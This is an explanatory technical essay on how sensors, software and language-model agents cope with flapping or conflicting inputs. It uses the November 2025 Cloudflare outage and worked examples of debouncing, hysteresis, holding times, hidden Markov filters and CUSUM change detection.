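# How agents behave when their inputs oscillate or contradict each other

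## Oscillating and contradictory inputs, and the two ways of failing

Any system that acts on reports from sensors, databases, tools or people will sometimes receive reports that oscillate or contradict each other. An oscillating input switches back and forth faster than the system can usefully act on it, which network engineers call flapping. Contradictory inputs are reports about the same fact that cannot be reconciled. Flight computers, driving systems, factory alarms and software agents that run on language models all face these problems. Their only information about the world comes from such reports, so each needs a rule for how much a new report should change its estimate of the facts and its next action.

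On 18 November 2025 an oscillating input took down much of the network of Cloudflare, a company whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors. According to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the trouble began at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the permissions on a database. Every five minutes a query on that database built a file of "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell automated visitors from human ones, and the network copied the file to all its machines. After the change the query returned duplicate rows, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that routes traffic had a limit of 200 features, so it crashed when it read the file. Because the engineers were rolling the change out gradually, the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated node of the database cluster and a good one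 when it ran on a node that had not yet been updated. The network failed, recovered when the next good file arrived, and failed again.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from a firm that monitors internet services, describes how the pattern looked from outside: a test of one service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. These recoveries misled the engineers, who suspected a large attack because a broken internal component usually stays broken. Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down too, and this seemed to confirm the suspicion. Eventually every node was producing bad files and the network stayed down. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped producing it at 14:24, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again with an older version of the file.

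### From the state of the world to an action

The routing software and the engineering team, both agents in a loose sense, acted on bad input that day, and the same loop describes them both. An agent receives an observation, which is a report on the state of the world from a sensor, tool or person. It combines this with whatever it has kept of earlier observations to form a belief about the state, then picks an action to suit that belief. The action changes the world a little, and a new observation arrives. The routing software had hardly any belief, since it loaded whatever file came last. The engineers observed a graph of error rates and worked on the belief that they were under attack, and their first actions, such as limiting accounts, left the faulty query untouched.

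A language-model agent runs this loop in text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, the software that runs it. On its own, the model takes in text, outputs text and stops, with no memory between calls. It can write a request to search the web or run a program, but the harness has to carry the request out. The harness also calls the model, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in much the same sense, and notes that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together.

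The tool's output serves as the agent's observation. The agent's belief is harder to locate than a thermostat's because it depends on all the text the model reads at each step, which normally includes earlier tool outputs. If a tool first reports that a file exists and later that it does not, the model reads both statements together.

### Five causes of an unstable input

The right response to a flip in a report depends on its cause, which the flip alone does not reveal. The simplest cause is noise near a threshold. Wang and Chen, in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, studied a power plant in Shandong where an alarm went off whenever the spread between the readings of 54 temperature sensors on a generator exceeded 8 degrees. The spread hovered close to that limit, and the alarm sounded 1,117 times in 24 hours, each time for less than six seconds.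 An agent should give such a crossing very little weight and wait for more readings.

Averaging readings over time doesn't help with an intermittent fault like Cloudflare's, because a good file and one that crashes the software reading it have no useful average. The agent should reject the bad item, keep the last good one and have somebody repair the source. Cloudflare had rebuilt its systems in a similar way by May 2026. Its software now keeps using the old configuration when it can't read a new one, and new configurations reach the network in stages.

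Sometimes an input oscillates because the thing it measures is oscillating. In the same Shandong plant, the water in a heater kept rising and falling across its 38 mm alarm level, which set off 244 alarms in 24 hours and had gone on for more than six months. These alarms were accurate, so an agent that discounted them as noise would have been wrong about the water, though it need not have acted on each one. Wang and Chen filter these alarms out too, because no operator ever responded to them. Their reason concerns whether the alarms are worth acting on, not whether they are true.

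An agent's own actions can also affect what it observes. After Cloudflare restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries overwhelmed its customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. Each retry made the next failure more likely. Better sensing would not have helped, because the failed logins were already accurate observations. The remedy is to retry less or, as Cloudflare did, to add capacity.

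The last cause is an adversary. Georgia Tech (2026) recounts how false GPS signals made the container ship MSC Antonia seem to jump around the chart. The disoriented crew ran it aground, and the salvage took more than five weeks. Such interference is common. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) covers position broadcasts from over 367,000 vessels in the winter of 2024–25 and identifies 31 persistent hotspots of anomalies, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. A rule that trusts any signal that lasts long enough is weak against an attacker who can sustain a false signal for that long. The navigator needs a source outside the attacker's control, such as radar or a bearing on the shore.

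Noise and real change are the pair most easily confused, and they call for opposite adjustments. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, show why with a standard formula for tracking a drifting quantity. After each reading the agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards that reading, where

$$\alpha = \frac{w+v}{w+v+s}.$$

Here w is the agent's current uncertainty, v (volatility) is the variance of the change in the true value at each step, and s (stochasticity) is the variance of the measurement error. When all three equal 1, the agent moves two thirds of the way to the new measurement. It should move only a fifth of the way if s rises to 8, and nine tenths of the way if v rises to 8 instead.

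Yet readings vary more both when the true value moves more and when measurement error grows, so an agent cannot tell the two apart by the size of a surprise. It can use the order of the readings instead. A value that has really moved tends to stay near its new place, so successive readings resemble each other, while measurement error is independent from one reading to the next. This test assumes that the true value drifts, so it would miss the real changes in a switch that flipped at every reading.

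People seem to adjust correctly for volatility but not for noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants learned faster when the world was more volatile, as they should. They made no overall adjustment for noise, and when volatility was low, extra noise made them update faster when it should have slowed them down.

### Contradiction at one moment and contradiction over time

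Two sources can disagree at the same moment, or one source can reverse itself. The first is common in web search. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators sorted 458 queries by the kind of disagreement among the retrieved pages. In two of the examples, the agent receives figures that do not match, but it should handle them differently. Pages on how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38 because the number had grown and the pages dated from different times, so the agent should prefer the newest. On when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one page wrongly gave 30 May 2017, the date of the finale. The season had started on 4 April, so the agent should disregard that page.

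The annotators attributed the conflicts in 62 queries to outdated pages and in only 5 to false ones. That ratio does not carry over to other inputs, because the researchers picked the queries and search engines already rank unreliable pages lower. Having so few false cases also limits what can be learned from the collection about detecting falsehood. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) still relies on it, with four such cases in its test portion. Another 115 queries drew answers that differed without contradicting each other. For example, "CI" in police usage can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector.

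The marriage count is a contradiction over time, although its parts arrived together. When one source reverses itself, the agent first has to determine whether the fact changed. A Cloudflare test that passed at 11:35 and failed at 11:40 did not contradict itself, because the service had gone down in between. The premiere date of a television season cannot change, so a source that gives one date and then another has been wrong at least once. Much of what agents deal with, such as whether a file exists, a flight has seats left or a door is closed, may or may not have changed since the agent last checked. An agent can compare sources that disagree at one moment, and take a vote if there are three or more, but it can compare a lone source that reverses itself only with that source's earlier reports.

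### Chasing, lock-in and the price of waiting

An agent is chasing when it changes its belief or action with every new report, as Cloudflare's routing software did with every new file. The opposite failure is lock-in, in which the agent keeps a belief or routine after the world has changed. A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic describes a similar failure, in which some models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access explained away evidence from their tools that they were connected to the real internet.

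One failure is measured by false switches and the other by detection delay. A false switch is a change of belief or action caused by an error in the report when the world has not changed. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the agent's response. For example, a sensor might give a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 means that a door is open. The door is closed for seven readings and opens just before the eighth.

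| Reading | Door | Sensor value | Agent follows every reading | Agent waits for two in a row | Agent waits for three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | 0.42 | closed | closed | closed |
| 2 | closed | 0.47 | closed | closed | closed |
| 3 | closed | 0.56 | open | closed | closed |
| 4 | closed | 0.44 | closed | closed | closed |
| 5 | closed | 0.53 | open | closed | closed |
| 6 | closed | 0.46 | closed | closed | closed |
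| 7 | closed | 0.41 | closed | closed | closed |
| 8 | open | 0.58 | open | closed | closed |
| 9 | open | 0.63 | open | open | closed |
| 10 | open | 0.48 | closed | open | closed |
| 11 | open | 0.61 | open | open | closed |
| 12 | open | 0.66 | open | open | closed |
| 13 | open | 0.59 | open | open | open |

The agent that follows every reading has no delay, but it switches seven times for one real change. Three of those switches are false (at readings 3, 5 and 10) and three more undo them. Waiting for two agreeing readings prevents all the false switches and delays the real one by one reading. Waiting for three prevents no more false switches and delays the real one by five readings, because the stray 0.48 restarts the count. That agent is wrong about the door for longer than the agent that follows every reading. An agent that waited for four would still treat the door as closed at the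 end of the table.

Now suppose that the sensor was right and somebody was swinging the door back and forth. The chasing agent makes no mistakes, while the agent that waits for two matching readings registers only one of the seven changes. No rule for reading the sensor is best both when the sensor is wrong and when the door is really moving. Waiting for consecutive readings to agree is the simplest way to balance the risk of following false changes against the risk of missing real ones. Other filters include hysteresis and minimum holding times.

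Statisticians have quantified the tradeoff between late detection and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with CUSUM, a procedure that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. In the paper's example, the readings have a variance of 1, and their mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 samples after the change, while lowering the threshold to 1 caused a false alarm at sample 112.

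When false alarms are rare, no procedure can push the average delay, for a change at the least favourable moment, much below

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D},$$

where α now stands for the rate of false alarms per sample and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different the readings look after the change. CUSUM reaches this limit. For the shift of 0.1, D is 0.005, so each tenfold cut in false alarms costs about 460 further samples of delay. For a shift of 1, D is 0.5 and the same cut costs fewer than five. Caution is cheap when a real change would be obvious and very expensive when it would be faint.

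Cloudflare's customers made this trade-off on 18 November without a formula. Some could redirect their traffic around Cloudflare, but they would lose its protection and speed. When the social network X did so, the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. ThousandEyes saw the first customers leave at 11:48, as Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, and estimates that they had waited about half an hour. Some returned within hours of the repair, while others stayed away for a day or longer in case the repair did not hold. Cloudflare's own remedy of keeping the last good file involves a similar trade-off. The company refreshes that file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, so a network that kept an old one too long would stop recognising new bots.

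## Debouncing, hysteresis and minimum holding times

The agents in the door example that waited for two or three matching readings were using a debouncer. The name comes from push-buttons, whose metal contacts rebound when they meet, so a computer reading the switch may register several presses when a person made only one. In *A Guide to Debouncing*, Ganssle (2004) operated 18 switches hard and softly, fast and slowly, and recorded them with an oscilloscope. Excluding two outliers, the switches bounced for 1.6 milliseconds on average and never for more than 6.2, so a program can wait that long for the signal to settle.

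A debouncer changes the state it reports only after n consecutive readings have disagreed with that state. As before, a sensor value above 0.5 counts as "open".

```
state = closed, count = 0
for each reading:
    if reading = state:   count = 0
    otherwise:            count = count + 1
    if count = n:         state = reading, count = 0
```

Two of Ganssle's switches, with rubber contacts, did not bounce. Their voltage rose smoothly from 0 to 5 volts, but the computer's reading flickered for about a millisecond because an ordinary logic chip may read a voltage between 0.8 and 2 volts as either a zero or a one. Ganssle recommends a Schmitt trigger for these switches. This circuit has hysteresis, which means that it turns on at one threshold, turns off at a lower one, and keeps its previous state between the two.

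```
for each value:
    if state = closed and value >= high:        state = open
    otherwise if state = open and value <= low: state = closed
```

Unlike a debouncer, a minimum holding time lets the first change through at once and then blocks any further change for a set period.

```
for each reading at time t:
    if reading differs from state and t - last_switch > hold:
        state = reading, last_switch = t
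```

The period here is fixed, whereas some network routers use a penalty that grows with every switch.

The table shows all three devices applied to a new set of readings from the door sensor. The door is closed for eight readings and opens just before the ninth.

| Reading | Door | Sensor value | Debouncer: three in a row | Hysteresis: open at 0.6, close at 0.4 | Holding time: three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
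| 1 | closed | 0.44 | closed | closed | closed |
| 2 | closed | 0.52 | closed | closed | open |
| 3 | closed | 0.47 | closed | closed | open |
| 4 | closed | 0.53 | closed | closed | open |
| 5 | closed | 0.45 | closed | closed | open |
| 6 | closed | 0.71 | closed | open | open |
| 7 | closed | 0.43 | closed | open | closed |
| 8 | closed | 0.38 | closed | closed | closed |
| 9 | open | 0.57 | closed | closed | closed |
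| 10 | open | 0.62 | closed | open | closed |
| 11 | open | 0.55 | open | open | open |
| 12 | open | 0.64 | open | open | open |
| 13 | open | 0.48 | open | open | open |
| 14 | open | 0.58 | open | open | open |
| 15 | open | 0.61 | open | open | open |
| 16 | open | 0.59 | open | open | open |

An agent that followed every reading would switch nine times here and be wrong about the door at four readings. The debouncer switches once, two readings late. Hysteresis removes the wobble around 0.5 but lets through the spike at reading 6. The holding time also cuts the nine switches to three, but it is wrong at seven readings because it accepts the stray 0.52 and then has to hold that state.

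A slightly different sequence would have changed the ranking. If reading 3 had been 0.52 instead of 0.47, the debouncer would have had the three consecutive readings it needed, reported an open door at reading 4 and stayed wrong until the door opened. The two-threshold switch would have been unaffected, because hysteresis depends only on the size of a deviation, whereas debouncing depends only on how long it lasts.

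Combining debouncing with hysteresis can make a device miss a real change. If the device required two readings in a row beyond the outer threshold, it would ignore the spike. But it would still report a closed door at the end of the table, because no two consecutive readings reach 0.6 after the door opens.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that a sensor takes 10 samples a second and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A debouncer makes a false switch when a correct reading is followed by n wrong ones, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ at any given sample. There are 36,000 samples in an hour, so requiring three in a row still gives

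$$36{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^3 \approx 32$$

false switches an hour. With no debouncing the figure is 3,240, and requiring five in a row brings it down to 0.32, or about one in three hours.

Going from three to five adds two samples, or 0.2 seconds, to the detection delay if every reading after the change is correct. The average cost is higher because one wrong reading restarts the count. If q is the chance that a reading is correct, the average number of readings before n correct ones arrive in a row is

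$$\frac{1-q^n}{(1-q)\,q^n}.$$

With q at 0.9, this comes to 3.7 readings for three in a row and 6.9 for five, a difference of 3.2. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, by Adnan, Izadi and Chen, uses Markov processes to calculate such delays for factory alarms. Engineers in that field call the debouncer a delay timer and hysteresis a deadband.

Each further reading that a debouncer requires also adds more delay than the one before. Raising the requirement from four readings to five adds 1.7 readings of delay on average, while raising it from 19 to 20 adds more than eight. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence, avoids this because a single contrary reading lowers the total without necessarily resetting it to zero. Debouncers are popular because they are simple, and for small n they perform almost as well as CUSUM.

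A holding time works badly with the same sensor. Suppose the agent follows each reading but must keep any new state for 50 readings, or five seconds. When the agent is in the right state and free to switch, an error arrives after 10 readings on average and locks it into the wrong state for the next 50. Once that hold ends, the agent corrects itself almost immediately and must then keep the right state for 50 readings. The number of switches falls tenfold, from about 6,500 an hour to 650, but the agent is now wrong 46% of the time, compared with 10% for the sensor itself.

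A holding time does limit how often an agent switches, whatever the errors in its inputs. With a five-second hold, no input can cause more than about 720 switches an hour. This is useful when each switch wears out a motor or interrupts a service. It makes most sense to filter the readings first and apply the hold to the action, so that the agent's belief can still change while its action stays fixed.

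### Why a wide enough gap prevents false switches

Hysteresis also has a guarantee with a short proof. Let H be the threshold for switching on and L the threshold for switching off, with a gap g = H − L, and suppose the agent's estimate is always within e of the true value.

If the device switches on, the estimate has reached at least H, so the true value is at least H − e. If it later switches off, the estimate has fallen to L or lower, so the true value is at most L + e. Between the two switches, the true value must therefore have fallen by at least

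$$(H-e)-(L+e) = g-2e.$$

The same argument applies to a switch off followed by a switch on. If g is larger than 2e, this distance is positive, so the true value must change between the two switches. Noise alone can then cause at most one switch, when the device starts in the wrong state for the value.

For a moving value, every switch after the first uses up at least g − 2e of movement, and no stretch of movement counts twice. If V is the total distance that the true value travels, up and down added together, then

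$$\text{number of switches} \le 1+\frac{V}{g-2e}.$$

With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, errors of at most e = 0.08 and a true value that travels 1.2 in total, there can be up to 31 switches, because the gap of 0.2 exceeds 2e by only 0.04. Moving the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.65 raises that excess to 0.14 and lowers the limit to nine. Widening the gap by half cuts the limit by more than two thirds because only the part of the gap beyond 2e limits switching.

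Ganssle describes a mechanical version of the same idea. A double-throw switch has a separate contact for each position, and a simple circuit changes state only when the moving part touches the opposite contact. The part may bounce, but never far enough to reach the other contact. He considers this the most effective way to debounce a switch, though designers rarely use it because such switches are bulky and expensive.

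In *Eureka*, Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound for a system of language-model agents that works on long research problems. The system repeatedly estimates whether giving part of a task to a specialised agent would save effort compared with carrying on with a general one. Switching also takes effort, since the system has to build the new agent and move the work across. The estimated saving replaces the door sensor's value in the formula, which is otherwise identical.

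They show that a system with a single threshold changes its arrangement at every step if the true value sits exactly on the threshold and the error alternates between +e and −e, however small e is. They also show that with two thresholds separated by a gap g, and a true value that moves by at most ρ per step, opposite switches are at least (g − 2e)/ρ steps apart. In the first door example, this minimum would be four steps for a ρ of 0.01. Hysteresis therefore produces its own minimum holding time when the world changes slowly, but that time shortens as the world changes faster.

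Wong and colleagues also quantify the loss from too wide a gap. If an outdated arrangement wastes at least ε per period, reacting d periods late wastes at least dε. The loss can continue indefinitely. Suppose the door sensor's true value falls from 0.7 to 0.49 and stays there. With errors of at most 0.08, the estimate never reaches 0.4, so the device never stops reporting an open door. A debouncer with its threshold at 0.5 would probably switch to reporting a closed door eventually. The same condition that rules out false switches makes this lock-in possible.

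The weak point of the proof is its assumption that errors are bounded. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, errors must stay below 0.1, and the spike in the table was much larger. Many sensors have errors that follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so in practice the two thresholds can make needless switches rare but can't rule them out. If the true value is midway between the thresholds, and each is three standard deviations away, a sensor with 10 independent samples a second causes about 49 needless switches an hour. At four standard deviations it causes about one an hour, and at five about one in four days.

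### When one direction costs more

All of these settings can differ for each direction of change. Ganssle's code for push-buttons has one waiting time for a press and another for a release, and he suggests a short one for the press because people notice a slow response. In his test, a light that came on 50 milliseconds after the press seemed instantaneous, but a delay of 100 milliseconds was noticeable. Which direction has the longer delay matters far more when a late response is dangerous, as with the one-second delay before emergency braking in Uber's test cars.

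*Compass* (Gravara, Herrera and Nastic, 2026) applies the idea to a question-answering service that runs on a single server and cannot add hardware. The service can run in several configurations. In tests, the fastest answered 95% of requests within about 200 milliseconds and scored 0.761 for accuracy, while the most accurate took about 700 milliseconds and scored 0.853. A controller switches to a faster configuration when the queue of waiting requests grows too long.

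Compass calculates both thresholds from the response time the operator has promised. Suppose that is 1,500 milliseconds, and the service is in a middle configuration that handles 95% of requests within 450 milliseconds. That leaves 1,050 milliseconds for waiting. If an average request takes 350 milliseconds, three requests can wait, and a fourth triggers the move to the faster configuration. Before moving to the most accurate configuration, the controller checks whether it could handle the present queue. That configuration would leave 700 milliseconds for waiting after a safety buffer of 100, and at 500 milliseconds per request, only one request could wait. So the controller moves up in accuracy only when the queue is empty. The gap between the thresholds comes from the consequences of each mistake rather than a guess about noise.

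The holding times also differ by direction. The controller switches to a faster configuration immediately, or almost immediately, because a surge in requests breaks the promise at once. It waits several seconds, for example five, before switching back, in case the surge returns. Gravara and colleagues call this wait a cooldown but describe it as waiting for sustained low load, which is a different rule. A cooldown would allow the switch back on a single low reading once five seconds had passed since the last switch, whereas a debouncer would require the load to stay low for five seconds.

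In three-minute tests with surges and bursts of requests, Compass met its target for 90–98% of requests. Under one surge, the most accurate configuration, used alone, met the target for 24%. The tests compared Compass with fixed configurations, not with the same controller without cooldowns, so they are stronger evidence for switching in general than for the five-second cooldown.

*Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance combines several of these devices in HeteroScale, which adds and removes servers for language models across tens of thousands of graphics processors. The system divides the number of servers the load requires by the number now running. It adds servers if the ratio rises above one by more than a set margin and removes them if it falls below one by more than another. With 100 servers running and both margins at 10%, it would do nothing as long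 as the load required between 90 and 110. It also enforces a minimum interval between changes, which can differ for additions and removals, and limits the size of each change. A version that responds to slow answers adds 10 or 20% of capacity at a time but removes only 5%.

HeteroScale also reduces the harm from false switches. Before removing a server, it stops sending requests to that server but leaves it running and monitors response times. If they get worse, the server immediately starts receiving requests again, without a slow restart. When a switch is this easy to undo, an agent can reasonably make it on weaker evidence.

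However, thresholds and holding times did not make up for a poor signal. Li and colleagues replayed eight hours of real traffic to compare several measures of load. The version that set the number of servers by the time before an answer begins had both protections, yet it repeatedly added too many servers and then corrected itself. Response times hardly change at low load and rise sharply at high load, so they give little idea of how many servers are missing. The number of tokens (pieces of text) generated per second follows the load more evenly, and ByteDance chose it as its main signal.

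### Errors that come in runs

The debouncer's arithmetic assumes that one wrong reading doesn't make another more likely. If the error rate stays at 10% but a wrong reading is followed by another 70% of the time, runs of three or more errors occur about 530 times an hour instead of 32. Runs of five or more occur about 260 times an hour instead of once in three hours. To get back to one false switch in three hours, the agent would have to wait for 24 readings in a row, or 2.4 seconds.

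Errors in a real device can be far from independent, as one of Ganssle's two outliers shows. This red push-button bounced for up to 157 milliseconds when released. In one test it gave a steady "one" for 81 milliseconds, then a steady "zero" for 42, before settling on the correct "one". A routine on Ganssle's page samples every 5 milliseconds and waits for eight matching readings. With independent errors 10% of the time, it would make a false switch about once in six days. This button could have caused one with a single release, because 42 milliseconds is long enough for eight wrong readings. Waiting 50 milliseconds, the top of the range Ganssle recommends, would have rejected that "zero".

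Hospital alarms have the same problem on a longer timescale. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that waiting 14 seconds before sounding an alarm in intensive care cut false alarms by 50%, and waiting 19 seconds cut them by 67%. Among 316,688 alarms recorded over a year in trauma resuscitation, a 2-second delay would have removed 25% and a 5-second delay 49%. The trauma figures cover all alarms, so some of those removed may have been real. Each extra second of delay in trauma care removes roughly an eighth of the remaining alarms. This suggests that many of the disturbances last for several seconds, because such delays would remove nearly all the false alarms if errors were independent from one moment to the next.

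The alarm on the Shandong generator was an easier case, because a six-second delay would have silenced it completely.

### Disturbances in step with the filter

Periodic interference is harder to filter than random noise with the same error rate. Random errors seldom form long runs, so each extra reading the filter requires removes most of the remaining false switches. A regular disturbance produces runs of equal length, so the filter removes either all of them or none. If a report alternates between two "open" and two "closed" readings, a debouncer that requires three matching readings in a row never switches. If the runs are three readings long, the same debouncer passes on every change, two readings late.

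Sample timing can turn short disturbances into long runs of wrong readings. Suppose that interference from mains electricity at 50 cycles a second spoils the signal for 2 milliseconds of every 20. A sensor that takes a sample every 20 milliseconds always catches the same point in the cycle. There is a 90% chance that all its readings are right and a 10% chance that they are all wrong, so requiring more matching readings doesn't help. If the mains runs slightly fast, at 50.1 cycles a second, the samples drift through the cycle and the sensor is wrong for one second in every ten. A debouncer that requires five matching readings would then make 360 false switches an hour, while the formula for independent errors predicts fewer than two.

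Sampling every 7 milliseconds would solve the problem at 50 Hz, because two consecutive samples could never both fall within the bad 2 milliseconds. Ganssle therefore warns against sampling in step with mains electricity, and reports hearing that some car makers have to avoid sampling at the steering column's vibration frequency.

A holding time can prolong the errors caused by a disturbance that recurs at a matching interval. For example, an agent might have to keep each new state for three further readings while every eighth reading from its sensor is wrong. The agent accepts the wrong reading, holds that state for three more readings, corrects itself at the next and holds the correction for three. It is then free to switch just as the next wrong reading arrives, so it is wrong half the time even though the sensor is wrong only an eighth of the time. A related weakness in a flight computer's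 filter contributed to the sudden dives of Qantas flight 72 in 2008, after false spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart.

Sampling at random moments breaks the match, so the mains interference would spoil a random tenth of the readings and the debouncer's arithmetic would hold again. This works only if the oscillation is in the measurement, not in the thing being measured. The water level in the Shandong heater really was rising and falling, so it would have crossed the alarm level just as often however the plant timed its readings.

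## Estimating a state that may really be switching

Debouncers and two-threshold switches output a state but not the probability that it is correct. An agent that has to tell a faulty reading from a real change can instead keep a probability for each state and update it with every reading. The standard method for two states is the hidden Markov filter. The state is hidden because the agent sees only the sensor's readings, and the process is Markov because the chance of a switch depends only on the current state.

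Let p be the probability that the door is open, h the chance that it really switches between one reading and the next, and q the chance that a reading is correct. Before each reading, the agent allows for a switch that it has not seen:

$$p^- = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p).$$

It then takes account of the reading. After a report of "open", the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{q\,p^-}{q\,p^- + (1-q)(1-p^-)}.$$

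After a report of "closed", q and 1 − q swap places. The result is called the posterior probability, the probability of a state given the evidence so far. The second step is simpler in odds, the probability of a state divided by the probability of its opposite. For example, a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. A report of "open" multiplies the odds that the door is open by q/(1 − q), and a report of "closed" divides them by the same number.

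Suppose the sensor is right 80% of the time and the door has a 1% chance of switching at each step. Each reading then multiplies or divides the odds that it's open by four. After a long run of "open", the probability levels off at 99.7%, because the chance of an unseen switch cancels whatever the next reading adds. Three reports of "closed" in a row bring it down to 95%, then 80%, then 49%. If an agent assumed the door could never switch, its probability would keep rising toward 100%, causing severe lock-in. After 50 reports of "open", it would need 50 of "closed" just to return to even odds.

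*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) expresses the filter in log odds, so that evidence adds up, and shows how strongly the agent's estimate depends on the switching rate it expects. At a rate of zero, the agent weights all readings equally, while at 0.5 it uses only the latest one. Between these extremes, an agent that expects a higher rate detects changes sooner but identifies a steady state less reliably. The choice of rate matters most when each reading is weak evidence.

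### A correct belief that still leads to chasing

If the readings alternate strictly and the agent starts with no idea about the door, its belief moves like this:

| Reading | Report | Probability of "open" before the reading | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | closed | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 3 | open | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 4 | closed | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 5 | open | 0.48 | 0.79 |
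| 6 | closed | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Eventually | open | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Eventually | closed | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The belief initially favors "open" only because that report came first. The 1% chance of a switch gradually removes this bias. By the hundredth reading, the probability of "open" alternates between about 0.68 and 0.34, and in the long run it alternates between 0.67 and 0.33.

These are the right probabilities for an agent that makes these assumptions. But if the agent treats the door as open whenever the probability is above 0.5, it changes its action at every reading, just as it would without a filter. This would be the best policy if changing actions had no downside, because the agent would always act on the more likely state. The filter doesn't account for that downside, so the rule that chooses an action from the probabilities has to.

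### Why switching costs call for two thresholds

Economists worked this out for firms that enter and leave a market. Suppose a firm can make a product for $100 a unit. Entering the market costs $400 for each unit of yearly output, leaving costs another $100, and the interest rate is 5%. Interest on the two costs is $20 and $5 a year, so if today's price were certain to last, the firm should enter at any price above $120 and leave at any price below $95.

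*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) shows that when the price moves at random, a firm should enter only at a higher price than the one at which it should leave. An idle firm that enters gives up the option of waiting to see whether the price falls back, and an active firm that leaves gives up the chance of a recovery. Dixit found a substantial gap between the two prices even when entry costs were small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the same reasoning to explain why firms stay in business through long periods of operating losses.

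An agent with an unreliable sensor acts on the probability of a state instead of a price. *Sequential tracking of an unobservable two-state Markov process under Brownian noise* (Muravlev, Urusov and Zhitlukhin, 2019) gives the agent a penalty of 1 for each unit of time it acts on the wrong state and a fixed penalty for each change of action, with later penalties discounted. It proves that the best policy has two thresholds on the posterior probability, unless the penalty for switching is so large that the agent should never switch. In the paper's worked example, the state switches once every four units of time on average, and the penalty for changing action is 0.25. The agent should then switch to one action when the probability rises to 0.82 and to the other when it falls to 0.18.

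In that case, a single permanent change of action would be worth making at a probability of 0.59. The agent should still wait for 0.82, because it loses little by waiting a little longer, and the next few readings may save it from switching there and back. If the penalty for changing action were 1.33 or more, the agent should never switch, however sure it was, because the state would probably change again before the gains from switching made up for the penalty.

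The best thresholds for the door depend on the consequences of each action, but this pair would stop the agent from chasing alternating readings, which never take the probability above 0.80 or below 0.33. The agent would also respond more slowly to a real change. After a long run of "open", it would need five reports of "closed" in a row before acting on them, whereas with a single threshold at 0.5 it would need three.

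The two thresholds need not be the same distance from 0.5. Bayraktar and Ludkovski (2007), in *Sequential Tracking of a Hidden Markov Chain Using Point Process Observations*, calculate them for a monitor that announces whether a system is normal or in a state of alarm. Suspicious events arrive four times as often during an alarm, and alarms end three times as fast as they begin. With plenty of time left, the monitor should keep announcing "normal" even when an alarm is quite likely, because the alarm will probably end soon and the penalty for a brief error is smaller than the penalty for switching to "alarm" and back. It has no such reason to delay switching from "alarm" to "normal". Close to the end of the monitoring period, it should stop switching, because too little time remains for a more accurate announcement to make up for the penalty.

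With unequal switching costs, one of the thresholds can disappear. *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) covers a system with a high and a low mode. The best policy may be to stay in one mode permanently, switch in one direction only, or use two thresholds, depending on how the long-run difference in profit compares with each switching cost.

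*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that the gap tends to widen as entry costs rise, but that the effect of volatility depends on the process that drives the price. An agent designer can therefore fairly safely widen the gap as the cost of switching rises, but has to work out case by case whether a more volatile environment also calls for a wider one.

### CUSUM, a test for one lasting change

Sometimes the agent only needs to know whether the door has opened and stayed open. The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM for this purpose in 1954. After reading number n, the running total is

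$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right),$$

where f₁ is the probability of the reading if the change has happened and f₀ its probability if it has not. Before the change, the total drifts down and stays near zero. After the change it drifts up towards the alarm threshold.

With the 80% sensor, every "open" adds log 4 and every "closed" subtracts log 4, so the agent can simply keep a count. It adds one for "open", takes one away for "closed" and never goes below zero. The averages for different thresholds are:

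| Alarm when the count reaches | Readings until a false alarm, door closed | Readings until detection, door open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 |

Each step up makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds about 1.7 readings of delay. A debouncer that requires five matching readings in a row does worse than the last line on both measures, with a false alarm every 3,905 readings and a delay of 10.3 readings.

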